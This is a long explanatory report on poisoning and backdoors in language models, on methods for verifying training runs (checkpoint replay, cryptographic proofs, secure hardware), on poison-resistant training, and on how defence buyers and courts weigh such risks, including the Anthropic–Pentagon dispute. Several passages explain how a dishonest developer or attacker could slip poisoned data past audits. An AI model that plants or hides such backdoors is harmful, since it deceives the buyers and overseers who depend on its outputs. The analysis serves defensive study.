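Openness may also help attackers, who can see which sites a developer uses and test their text against its filters. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep filters secret and divide the work so that few employees understand the whole system. Graf and colleagues agree that attackers could exploit open pipelines, but in their experiment, revising comments against the public filters helped little. Knowing which sites get through might help an attacker more, but nobody has measured this.

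If a developer publishes its corpus only after training, attackers can't use it to poison that model, though it may help them poison the next one. The developer could also show the corpus and filters to a few outside inspectors without publishing them. This would protect trade secrets and the filters but give up much of the public scrutiny.

### What the leading developers have disclosed

Large American developers publish information about their training data mainly to meet copyright and privacy obligations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's EU summaries name public datasets and crawlers. Anthropic also has a notice explaining its use of personal information, which describes how it gathers and filters training material. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* has an entry on training data for each of its models. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes it as "pretrained on large, diverse datasets", which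 would fit almost any commercial model.

Anthropic has been more open about the danger itself. It took part in the 250-document study, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". This admission is useful because Anthropic has access to its own models and data, which most buyers lack.

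In its February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also examined whether one of its own models could poison the training data of its successors, and it did the same for Claude Mythos Preview. This matters because developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A developer can keep nearly complete records of this data because it runs the older model itself and can log every request and answer. If it later found a fault in the older model, it could identify all the text that model had contributed, which is rarely possible for an anonymous author on the web.

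## What verified training can guarantee

Software developers were using old programs to build new ones long before AI models began to shape their successors. The most important of these tools is the compiler, which translates the source code that programmers write into an executable, the file that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how a compromised compiler could corrupt other programs without changing their source code.

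Thompson changed a C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix operating system's login program and added a secret password that worked for every account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes back in. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the corrupt executable would get another corrupt executable.

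A company could publish a clean dataset but train its model on something else, or it could add a backdoor in the last hour of training. Hashes and signatures would not reveal either trick.

### Rebuilding with an independent compiler

David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a reply to Thompson from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, where a compiler was built from its own source code, the check has three steps:

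1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting executable to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

The executable from the first step will differ from the suspect one, because different compilers produce different machine code. But if the suspect is uncompromised, the two should behave identically, since both come from the same source, and should therefore produce identical files when they compile that source. If the suspect has been inserting extra code, the files will differ unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching attack.

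Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on GCC, a large and widely used C compiler, using an Intel compiler as the independent check. The first comparison failed because GCC's build process had mistakenly copied one library instead of rebuilding it. Once that was corrected, the files matched exactly. An earlier attempt, on the copy of GCC distributed with the Fedora operating system, had failed because the project had not recorded enough detail to recreate its own executable.

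A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source code, but somebody still has to read the source code to check whether it is harmless.

### Why models are harder to rebuild

An AI model's training data and training program correspond to source code, and its finished parameters correspond to the executable. The equivalent of Wheeler's check would be to retrain the model on independent equipment. For a leading commercial model, that would cost about as much as the original run, and the new parameters wouldn't match the originals even if everyone were honest.

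The mismatch comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU combine the pieces in different orders.

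Each training step builds on the one before, so these tiny differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same model on three types of GPU with the same data and random seed (the number that determines every random choice), and got three different models. For this reason, Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that checking a model's hash reveals nothing about whether the developer trained it as its records describe.

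### Retraining parts of the run

An auditor can check samples of a training run instead of repeating all of it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that the developer give the auditor the training data, the code, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor can then retrain from one checkpoint on the data that supposedly came next, and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint.

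A dishonest developer might try to invent a false history that ends in the real model. For example, it could choose "random" starting parameters that are already close to the finished ones. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, ∘ joins strings, and r is a short number the developer picks, which allows the developer to run several experiments. The seed determines both the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one letter of one document produces a completely different order, which would not match the saved checkpoints.

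Retraining is expensive, so the auditor first looks for suspicious stretches with a cheaper test. Models briefly remember what they have just seen, and this memory can be measured as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen documents) − (loss on document d)

where W is a checkpoint and the loss is the model's prediction error. For documents that the developer really used, M usually peaks at the very next checkpoint. If the developer made up a checkpoint or skipped some of the declared data, the peak is missing or weaker. The test exposed two separate runs glued together and could detect the omission of as little as 5% of a stretch of data.

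It can't detect *added* data, because the auditor doesn't know which extra documents to test. Retraining can, but only if the addition is large enough to distinguish from the small mismatches that the auditor has to accept because of rounding. In the experiments, each stretch between checkpoints contained about 490 million tokens, and the smallest addition tested was 5%, or roughly 25 million tokens. That is nearly 60 times the size of the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet spot an inserted backdoor.

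### Making the arithmetic repeatable

If honest retraining gave exactly the same parameters every time, the auditor would not have to tolerate any mismatch. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this by calculating with more digits than the model needs and rounding after each operation. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the last few digits, so rounding removes the difference. Rounding fails when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The developer logs the direction of rounding in these borderline cases so that the auditor can copy it when necessary. This happened rarely, at most about 25 times per training step.

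The developer also saves a hash of each checkpoint in a Merkle tree, where each higher hash is computed from the two below it. If the auditor repeats the run and gets the same hash at the top, every checkpoint matches. If not, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time. Even with a million checkpoints, they would need only about 20 comparisons to find the first one that differs. A judge then only has to rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is lying.

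A developer could try to cheat by logging false rounding directions, but any model it produced this way would still come from the declared data. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this prevents the developer from planting a backdoor of its choice. The main drawback is that the auditor has to repeat the full training run. *Verde* (2025) describes a version in which several companies train the same model and a referee settles any disagreement. The total cost is two to ten times that of ordinary training.

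The largest exactly repeatable training run so far is *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model on 400 billion tokens. The researchers made every type of chip add numbers in the same fixed order and generate the same random numbers. They published all the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can replay any one of the 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. Even one undeclared document would almost certainly change the hash.

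Donaghy and colleagues' verified training program was about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary one on the same cluster. They could train on only a tenth as much text as was used for a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, which beats theirs on most benchmarks. They expect to reduce the overhead, mainly by calculating the hashes more efficiently. Few commercial developers would volunteer to train this way while it is this slow.

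### How many steps to check

No single auditor could replay the whole OPEN-1B training run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. Somebody would have to assign the steps, because volunteers choosing at random would often pick the same ones, and 80,957 replays would cover only about 63% of the run. Complete coverage matters because a dishonest developer needs only one false step to replace the model with a secretly altered copy, and can then continue training honestly.

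In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use spot checks that the developer can't predict. The training system keeps a signed chain that records, for every step, a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the parameters before and after. A separate program then chooses about 1% of the steps and replays them. The buyer only has to check the finished chain.

If replays were the only check and k steps were false, the chance of missing all of them would be

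0.99^k

The chance of missing every false step is less than 1% if there are 500 of them, but 37% if there are 100 and 99% if there is only one. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught undeclared data almost every time at doses known to be enough for poisoning, but they had spread the false data evenly through the run. A developer that controls its own training could concentrate the false data in a few steps. A crude swap might still cause an unusually large jump between checkpoints, but a subtle one might not.

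The program that chooses and replays the steps also runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. That seems reasonable for their first application, a public leaderboard of research models, but a defence ministry worried about a hostile state would want a stronger basis for trust. The chain is also useful even if it doesn't detect any cheating. If researchers later discover a poisoned document, a buyer could query the chain to find out whether the model had trained on it.

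An auditor can also choose to check the training steps that look most suspicious. *ReplayAudit* (2026) does this for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, using sealed records of the loss and the size of each update. This cut the median auditing time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had changed the learning rate. But it raised the time by 38% when the trainer skipped updates in a way that wasn't flagged as suspicious, so a cheater who knows what the auditor looks for could make the method slow the audit down.

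The methods differ in who pays for the checking:

| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost to the developer | Cost to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters for the full method; up to 1 billion for the memory test | Little beyond fixing the data order and saving checkpoints | 1.3% of the original computation, plus any retraining |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning only | 20–40% more time | The whole run again, with 30–70% more time |
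| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters | About five times the usual cost | One replay for each step checked |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Reading the signed chain |

### Cryptographic proofs

Unlike all these methods, a cryptographic proof doesn't require anybody to repeat any of the training. The developer commits to its data and parameters by publishing something like a hash of each, then produces a proof that each training step followed from the one before. The checker verifies the proof with a short calculation and, if the proof is "zero-knowledge", learns nothing else about the data or the model. To hide even one false step, the developer would have to break the cryptography.

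The difficulty is that the proof takes a lot of computation to produce. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first such proof for deep learning. Liu and Sharma report that it needed less than a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters. A later system took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network of about the same size. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited the same step in six seconds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving that a finished model produced a given answer.

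Developers can reduce the work by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training in which the main model stays fixed and only a small add-on (an adapter) changes. In one setting, a step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove and less than 8 milliseconds to check, so even a laptop could check it easily. But at that proving speed, one machine would need about a century to cover the 400 billion tokens of OPEN-1B, and proving changes to the whole model would take longer still. Many machines could share the job, but developers would still have to pay for the same total computing time.

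Other proofs certify only the outcome. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves, with a single evaluation, that a model reaches a claimed level of performance. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of training steps, and the system handled models with about a hundred times as many parameters as the earlier systems it was compared with did. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the auditor can choose the inputs for such an evaluation. For a buyer worried about tampering, this kind of proof is much weaker than a proof of every training step, because a model with a dormant backdoor could perform just as well on those inputs. The proof would show that the developer had a capable model, but not what else was in the training data.

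### Attestation by secure hardware

A chip can produce evidence of which computation it ran, without anyone repeating the computation or proving it mathematically. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run programs in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key stored inside it, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the software also hashes the training data as it reads them, a buyer can check the signature and learn which program ran on which data.

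This would catch a developer that changed the training program or added undeclared data, provided that every machine in the cluster took part and the sealed program recorded everything it read. Because each chip does the training only once, the method might suit very large runs better than replays or proofs. It slows training, which Srivastava and colleagues mention but do not measure for a language model.

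They also point out a more serious weakness, which is that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can sign false statements, so the security guarantees are gone. The buyer must also trust whoever designed and made the chip. Thompson warned that a malicious change to the low-level code inside a processor would be almost impossible to detect. Relying on Nvidia may be acceptable for an American bank, since the bank's other computers depend on a few chipmakers anyway. It would probably be unacceptable to a government that regards the United States as an adversary.

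### Training that limits the damage

All these checks deal with a dishonest developer. Another kind of guarantee limits what poisoned data can do to a model, on the assumption that some will get into the training set.

Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed a simple way to do this in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The developer splits the training data into many parts, using a hash of each example to choose its part, and trains a separate model on each one. The models vote on every answer. Because each example's part depends only on its own hash, adding a bad example doesn't move any of the others.

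One bad document can therefore corrupt at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two votes. With 250 bad documents in 250 different parts, the lead shrinks by up to 500. An answer that leads by more than 500 votes must be the one the models would have given without the poison.

A lead of more than 500 votes requires at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all of them would have to agree. With 1,000 models, at least 751 would have to support the winner if all the others backed the same rival. The guarantee applies to individual answers, so a bank could check the margin on each one and send close votes to an employee. It also holds when nobody knows the trigger, which no search for backdoors can offer.

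Dividing the training data among many models makes each one weaker. If a developer divided ten trillion tokens among 501 models, each would get about 20 billion, which is enough for a model with one billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The models would also have to start from scratch, because a shared pretrained model could carry the same backdoor into all of them. Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. They could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 inserted images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs.

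Voting works best when there are few possible answers. Five hundred models might agree on whether a payment looks fraudulent, but they would rarely write the same report. They could vote on each word as they write, but then every word would need to win by a safe margin.

The method might protect a model better in practice than the guarantee suggests, because the guarantee assumes that one document is enough to corrupt a model. If an attacker needed a separate set of 250 poisoned documents to corrupt each of the 501 models, they would need about 63,000 to control a majority, and would have to craft them so that their hashes placed them in the right parts.

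The same idea may be more useful for human ratings. A developer could divide the ratings by rater, so that each rater affected only one reward model. To withstand five dishonest accounts, the winning answer would need a lead of more than ten votes, which is possible with 11 reward models if they all agree. Training these costs less than training 501 language models, although someone who controlled dozens of accounts could still defeat the scheme.

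### Limiting each example's influence

A developer can also train a single model while restricting how much each example can change it. In differentially private training, the program caps the size of the adjustment that any one example can cause, then adds random noise. In its simplest form, this ensures that adding or removing one document changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. For k documents, the limit is

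e^(kε)

To guarantee that 250 documents could not more than double the probability of a harmful outcome, ε would have to be below about 0.003. With ε = 1, a common choice for protecting personal data, the guarantee allows that probability to rise by a factor of up to e^250, which is no protection. The noise needed to reach 0.003 would probably ruin a language model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a cryptographic proof can show that a developer capped the adjustments and added the declared noise, so a buyer would not have to rely on the developer's word for those steps.

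Attackers may also adapt during training, for example by rating a chatbot's answers, watching how it changes and adjusting their next ratings. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated limits on the damage such an attacker can do, but only for very simple learning problems, such as estimating an average. They leave more complicated learning systems to future work. As an example of such a limit, suppose honest values average 10, the system accepts nothing above 100, and 1% of the values are hostile. However the attacker adapts, the long-run average can't rise above 10.9 (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100).

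### Is a secure large model impossible?

These defences all limit the influence of honest documents as well as hostile ones. If only 250 web pages mention a true fact, at most 250 of the voting models can learn it from them, and the correct answer may never lead by a safe margin.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi et al., 2022) argues that no method can escape this conflict between accuracy and security. According to the paper, high accuracy seems to require memorising large amounts of data, much of it from widely differing users, some of them fake. The paper surveys mathematical results that set a minimum error for any method of learning from such data, and concludes that there is a compelling case against the possibility of building large models that are both highly accurate and strongly secure.

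A small example shows where the minimum error comes from. Suppose 950 accounts rate a product 0 and 50 rate it 10. If the 50 are honest people with unusual tastes, the true average is 0.5. If they are fake, it is 0. The ratings are the same in both cases, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A million ratings in the same proportions wouldn't help. Fake accounts can pass as an honest minority more easily when honest users' ratings vary more.

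The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether the developer can check the 50 accounts and how much the model must memorise. Checking the accounts would solve the problem. This is impractical for anonymous web pages but quite possible for a few hundred contractors. A bank's model could look up rare facts in documents the bank trusts, so it would not have to learn them all in training.

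The minimum error also depends on the share of hostile data. If fake ratings were as rare as 250 documents in a commercial corpus, the minimum error in the average would be negligible. A backdoor causes harm on a few chosen prompts and may barely affect average accuracy, so a minimum average error neither proves that a model must contain a backdoor nor helps rule one out. The argument is strongest for subjects that few honest people write about, where a small group can supply most of the text. It gives good reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee that a model trained on anonymous data is reliable on every subject, but it doesn't show that any particular model is compromised or that a model can't be reliable on the subjects a buyer cares about.

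### An honest run on hostile data

Suppose a developer trains a commercial model as openly as OPEN-1B, and one of the declared documents is a hostile programming tutorial. Auditors who replay every step will find no mismatch, because the developer did train on the tutorial as declared. Wheeler's check has the same limit, but a programmer can read a compiler's source code and see what it does, while someone who read the tutorial might not see how it would change the model.

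A verified run would still make suspicions easier to test. If someone claimed that the tutorial had caused a backdoor, researchers could restart training from a checkpoint before the tutorial was used and leave it out. The dispute over DeepSeek R1 and the repository of jailbreaks remains open partly because no one outside the company can run this experiment. It would be expensive for a large model, especially if the document came early in the run.

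Partition voting does protect against the tutorial, whoever wrote it, but it requires hundreds of separate models and a limited set of possible answers. In principle, a developer could combine the two approaches by letting auditors verify the training of every voting model. The bank would then have evidence that the developer followed the declared procedure, and a limit on what a given number of hostile documents could do. It would still have to guess how many hostile documents there were, because a guarantee for 250 does not cover 251.

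Post-training is harder to verify than pretraining. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own answers during training, based on what it has learned so far, and the developer can't commit to that data in advance. The audit of OPEN-1B covers only pretraining. To verify the later stages in the same way, an auditor would have to reproduce the model's answers, the scores from every reward model or checking program, and the updates to the model. Where the scores depend on human raters, the auditor could confirm that the developer used the ratings it recorded, but couldn't determine why a rater preferred one answer to another.

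## How buyers decide what is trustworthy enough

Banks and defence ministries already depend on computers they can't fully check. An ordinary laptop contains chips from factories in several countries and an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody can vouch for everyone who worked on them. Buyers deal with this by asking for more evidence where a failure would do more harm. A ministry may let its press office use the laptop, but it will want to know much more about the computer in a missile. A company that sells AI models can fairly ask why a model should have to be fully checked when none of the buyer's other systems are.

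Judge Rita Lin similarly observed that many companies that sell the Pentagon ordinary software could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update unnoticed. She wrote this in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Software, chips and models

Buyers of ordinary software have also used compromised products without knowing it. In 2020, attackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-monitoring program from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, including several US government departments, and a security company noticed only after about nine months. Until then, Orion's users were no better off than users of a poisoned model. But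 once investigators knew about the attack, they could find the added code, and SolarWinds released clean versions within days.

A developer that discovers a backdoor in a model can't remove it by deleting a piece of code. Banerjee and Aarne explain that ordinary software follows instructions written by programmers, while a model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data, so poisoned data leaves no obvious sign for security tools to flag. Lin noted in the ruling that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a replacement. If the poisoned pages are still in the training data, the replacement may learn the same backdoor. The buyer also has to test again, because results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

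The difference between models and ordinary software is one of degree. Programmers overlooked a serious flaw in Bash, a widely used command-line program, for about 25 years, so being able to read code doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot a fault. Models also have one advantage for testing. According to evidence that the Pentagon did not dispute, a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it there. A ministry with the same arrangement can keep testing the exact version it uses, which is harder with software that changes every month.

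Chips are a closer match, because a buyer can't easily look inside a finished chip or repair it. From 2004, the Pentagon paid IBM to make sensitive chips in American factories under special security rules. But military orders are a tiny part of the chip market, too small to keep those factories at the cutting edge. IBM sold them in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips in 2018. Pentagon officials then began to favour buying chips from commercial factories and testing them.

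Khlaaf and colleagues accept part of the comparison. They write that AI systems consist of familiar hardware and software, which governments already know how to review, and that the new element is the training data, which takes the place of a specification. That distinction seems right. A buyer can review the servers, the access controls and the program that runs the model as it would for any other software system, and needs a new kind of evidence only for what the model has learned.

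### One model, two assurance cases

An assurance case sets out that evidence. It consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. (Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.) For example, a bank might claim that its emergency generator will start within 30 seconds of a power cut, and offer the records of 50 successful tests. The argument is that the tests resembled a real power cut. If the engineers always tested the generator with nothing connected to it, the records are still accurate but the argument fails.

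Suppose a defence ministry wants to use a commercial model to summarise public documents, such as foreign newspapers and official reports, for its analysts. It also wants to use the same model to recommend military targets to commanders.

The ministry might claim that fewer than one in 1,000 summaries will seriously mislead an analyst by accident, and that nobody could use the model to mislead analysts repeatedly without the ministry noticing. To support the first claim, it could test the model on 3,000 randomly chosen documents. If it found no serious errors, it could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

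The test is almost no evidence about a planted trigger, and an attacker could deliver one easily here, since anyone can publish a document. The ministry therefore needs something else to support the part about deliberate misuse. Its staff could compare a random 5% of summaries with the originals. The chance that 60 distorted summaries would all escape this check is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

So the ministry would very probably catch the distortion by the sixtieth time it appeared, provided the staff recognised it when they saw it. The ministry might well accept that level of risk, because the documents are public, the model can only write summaries, and an analyst who doubts a summary can open the original. But the check gives little protection against an attacker who needs to mislead one analyst only once. If a single bad summary could do great harm, the ministry should not rely on this case.

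For the targets, the ministry would have to claim something much stronger, that no adversary could use the model to direct an attack at the wrong people or to shield its own forces. Most of the same evidence then fails:

| Evidence | Summarising public documents | Recommending targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 realistic tests without a serious error | Limits accidental errors to about 0.1% | Limits accidental errors, but an attacker can wait for the moment that matters |
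| Checks on a random 5% of outputs | Would probably reveal repeated distortion | Would probably come too late, since one wrong strike is unacceptable |
| A second model from another developer | Cheap way to flag doubtful summaries | Useful, but both models may have learned from the same pages |
| A person who reviews the output | Can compare it with the original | Helps only if the person has independent information and enough time |
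| Full records of the training data | Helpful, but probably not worth much delay or expense | Needed for an investigation, but can't show that the sources were honest |
| Verified training | Hardly necessary | Rules out some cheating by the developer, but not hostile web pages |

A commander who must approve a model's targeting recommendations can reject bad ones, but may not notice targets the model left out. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous weapon with a backdoor that makes it avoid anything carrying a certain visual marker. A model with a similar backdoor might leave marked vehicles off its target list, and the commander would see nothing wrong.

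The ministry could give the model a smaller job, such as sorting incoming reports, while analysts who had not seen its output searched the original material for targets. The ministry would then need to show only that its decisions don't depend on whether the model is trustworthy, which is much easier to support. But the analysts would still do most of the work that the ministry had hoped to save.

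A written case is also only as reliable as the people who examine it. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. People could easily make the same assumption about a popular model that has caused no trouble so far.

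### Would separate military models help?

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest insulating military systems from commercial models altogether. This is quite practical for narrow tasks, and they note that models built for one military purpose can be better at it than general ones. A navy that wants to identify ships by sound can train a model on its own recordings, labeled by its own sailors, instead of on web pages. An adversary would still have a little influence over the data, because it controls how its ships sound while the navy is recording them.

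A general assistant needs far more text. If a ministry collected 100 million vetted documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, it would have 100 billion tokens. That is about a hundredth of what the largest commercial developers use, and enough to train a model with five billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The documents would also cover a limited range of subjects. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that neural networks can't solve tasks outside the data they learned from. If they are right, a model trained only on military files would answer questions about foreign politics or new software poorly. The ministry could add text by crawling and filtering the web itself, but it would then collect the same hostile pages as everyone else.

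Finding trustworthy raters would be easier. At five minutes each, a million comparisons would take about 83,000 hours, which 40 people could finish in a year, and a defence ministry can vet 40 people. But each person would supply 2.5% of the labels, so two disloyal raters would reach the 5% that corrupted a finished model in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, unless several people judged each pair.

A separate model would probably also be less capable. The Pentagon buys from several suppliers because the leading model changes so often, and a model that only one ministry pays for would be even more likely to fall behind. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems, but blamed the lack of agents and of connections to other software, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the models.

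The Pentagon uses versions of commercial models that their developers have adapted for government. It has had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025, and the models on GenAI.mil are also government-tuned. Some good reasons for adapting models are unrelated to poisoning. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix this.

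Adapting a model does not remove the risk that it was already compromised, since fine-tuning on clean data has often left part of a backdoor in place. The adaptation data can also be poisoned, although a ministry can check a small dataset much more thoroughly than a web crawl.

Adversaries can also study the commercial models underneath military ones, because those models are open to the public. Khlaaf and colleagues raise this problem in connection with other attacks, but it applies to planted triggers too. Someone who had planted a trigger could test on the public version whether it had survived post-training. A wholly separate military model would have the advantage of preventing that test, even if its training data were no cleaner.

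### What governments ask for in practice

Since 2025, the Pentagon has bought commercial models on a large scale. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that summer it gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. Lin's ruling describes some of the checks on Anthropic. The company got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received the highest security certification for unclassified cloud services. Each time Anthropic delivered a new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested it with realistic prompts and compared its answers with those of people and other models.

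These checks cover the company's security, its servers and the model's ordinary performance. They would support much of the assurance case for summaries. They are much weaker evidence against a trigger that a stranger planted through a web page, and Lin's account includes no check on where the training data came from.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write the framework's requirements into contracts. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, but the act lets the Pentagon decide what evidence a supplier must provide.

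The same act orders the Pentagon to remove models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, had published an evaluation of three of them in September 2025. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government as the American models did.

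These are good reasons not to give the models sensitive work, but they are not evidence of a backdoor, since anyone could exploit the weaknesses and the slant appeared in ordinary tests. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a more suspicious result. DeepSeek R1 normally wrote seriously insecure code in 19% of cases, but this rose to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line than a deliberate trigger. A buyer may reasonably reject the model without settling whether the effect was intended.

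A ban based on the developer's nationality addresses the risk that a hostile government controls the developer, but it doesn't stop an American company's crawler from collecting malicious pages.

Britain's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, from January 2025, addresses web data more directly. It warns that public training data may contain poison that nobody discovers until after training. It says developers should record at least the address of each page they collect and when they collected it, so that they can check their data when someone reports an attack. Developers could meet this modest requirement, but a buyer can't enforce it unless it is in the contract.

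The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so each member state decides what its armed forces must check. The act does cover banks, but its requirements also depend on how they use a model. It treats a system that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. A bank that uses the same model to summarise memos has no such duty.

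### The Anthropic designation

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree and formally designated it a risk on 3 March.

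Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic's terms would give the company a veto over military operations, and he complained about its statements to the press. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Only part of the memorandum was technical. In that part, Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that a black box from a hostile company could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

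The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. Lin set aside the designation under the older law on 27 August. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly argues about contract terms. By then the Pentagon had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

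On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier's motives don't matter, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might not be able to access a model already in use, but it decides how to train the next one, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

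Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", it should cover only deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), and the designation under the 2018 law stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.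 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned several rulings in the government's favour since 2018.

Neither court found that anyone had poisoned Claude. Under the majority's reading, a company can be a supply chain risk because it openly trains its model to refuse certain work, even if all its training data is harmless. A company that accepts any lawful use might avoid the supply chain risk label even if a stranger had planted a backdoor in its model. The label is therefore a poor guide for a bank that wants to know whether Claude has been compromised.

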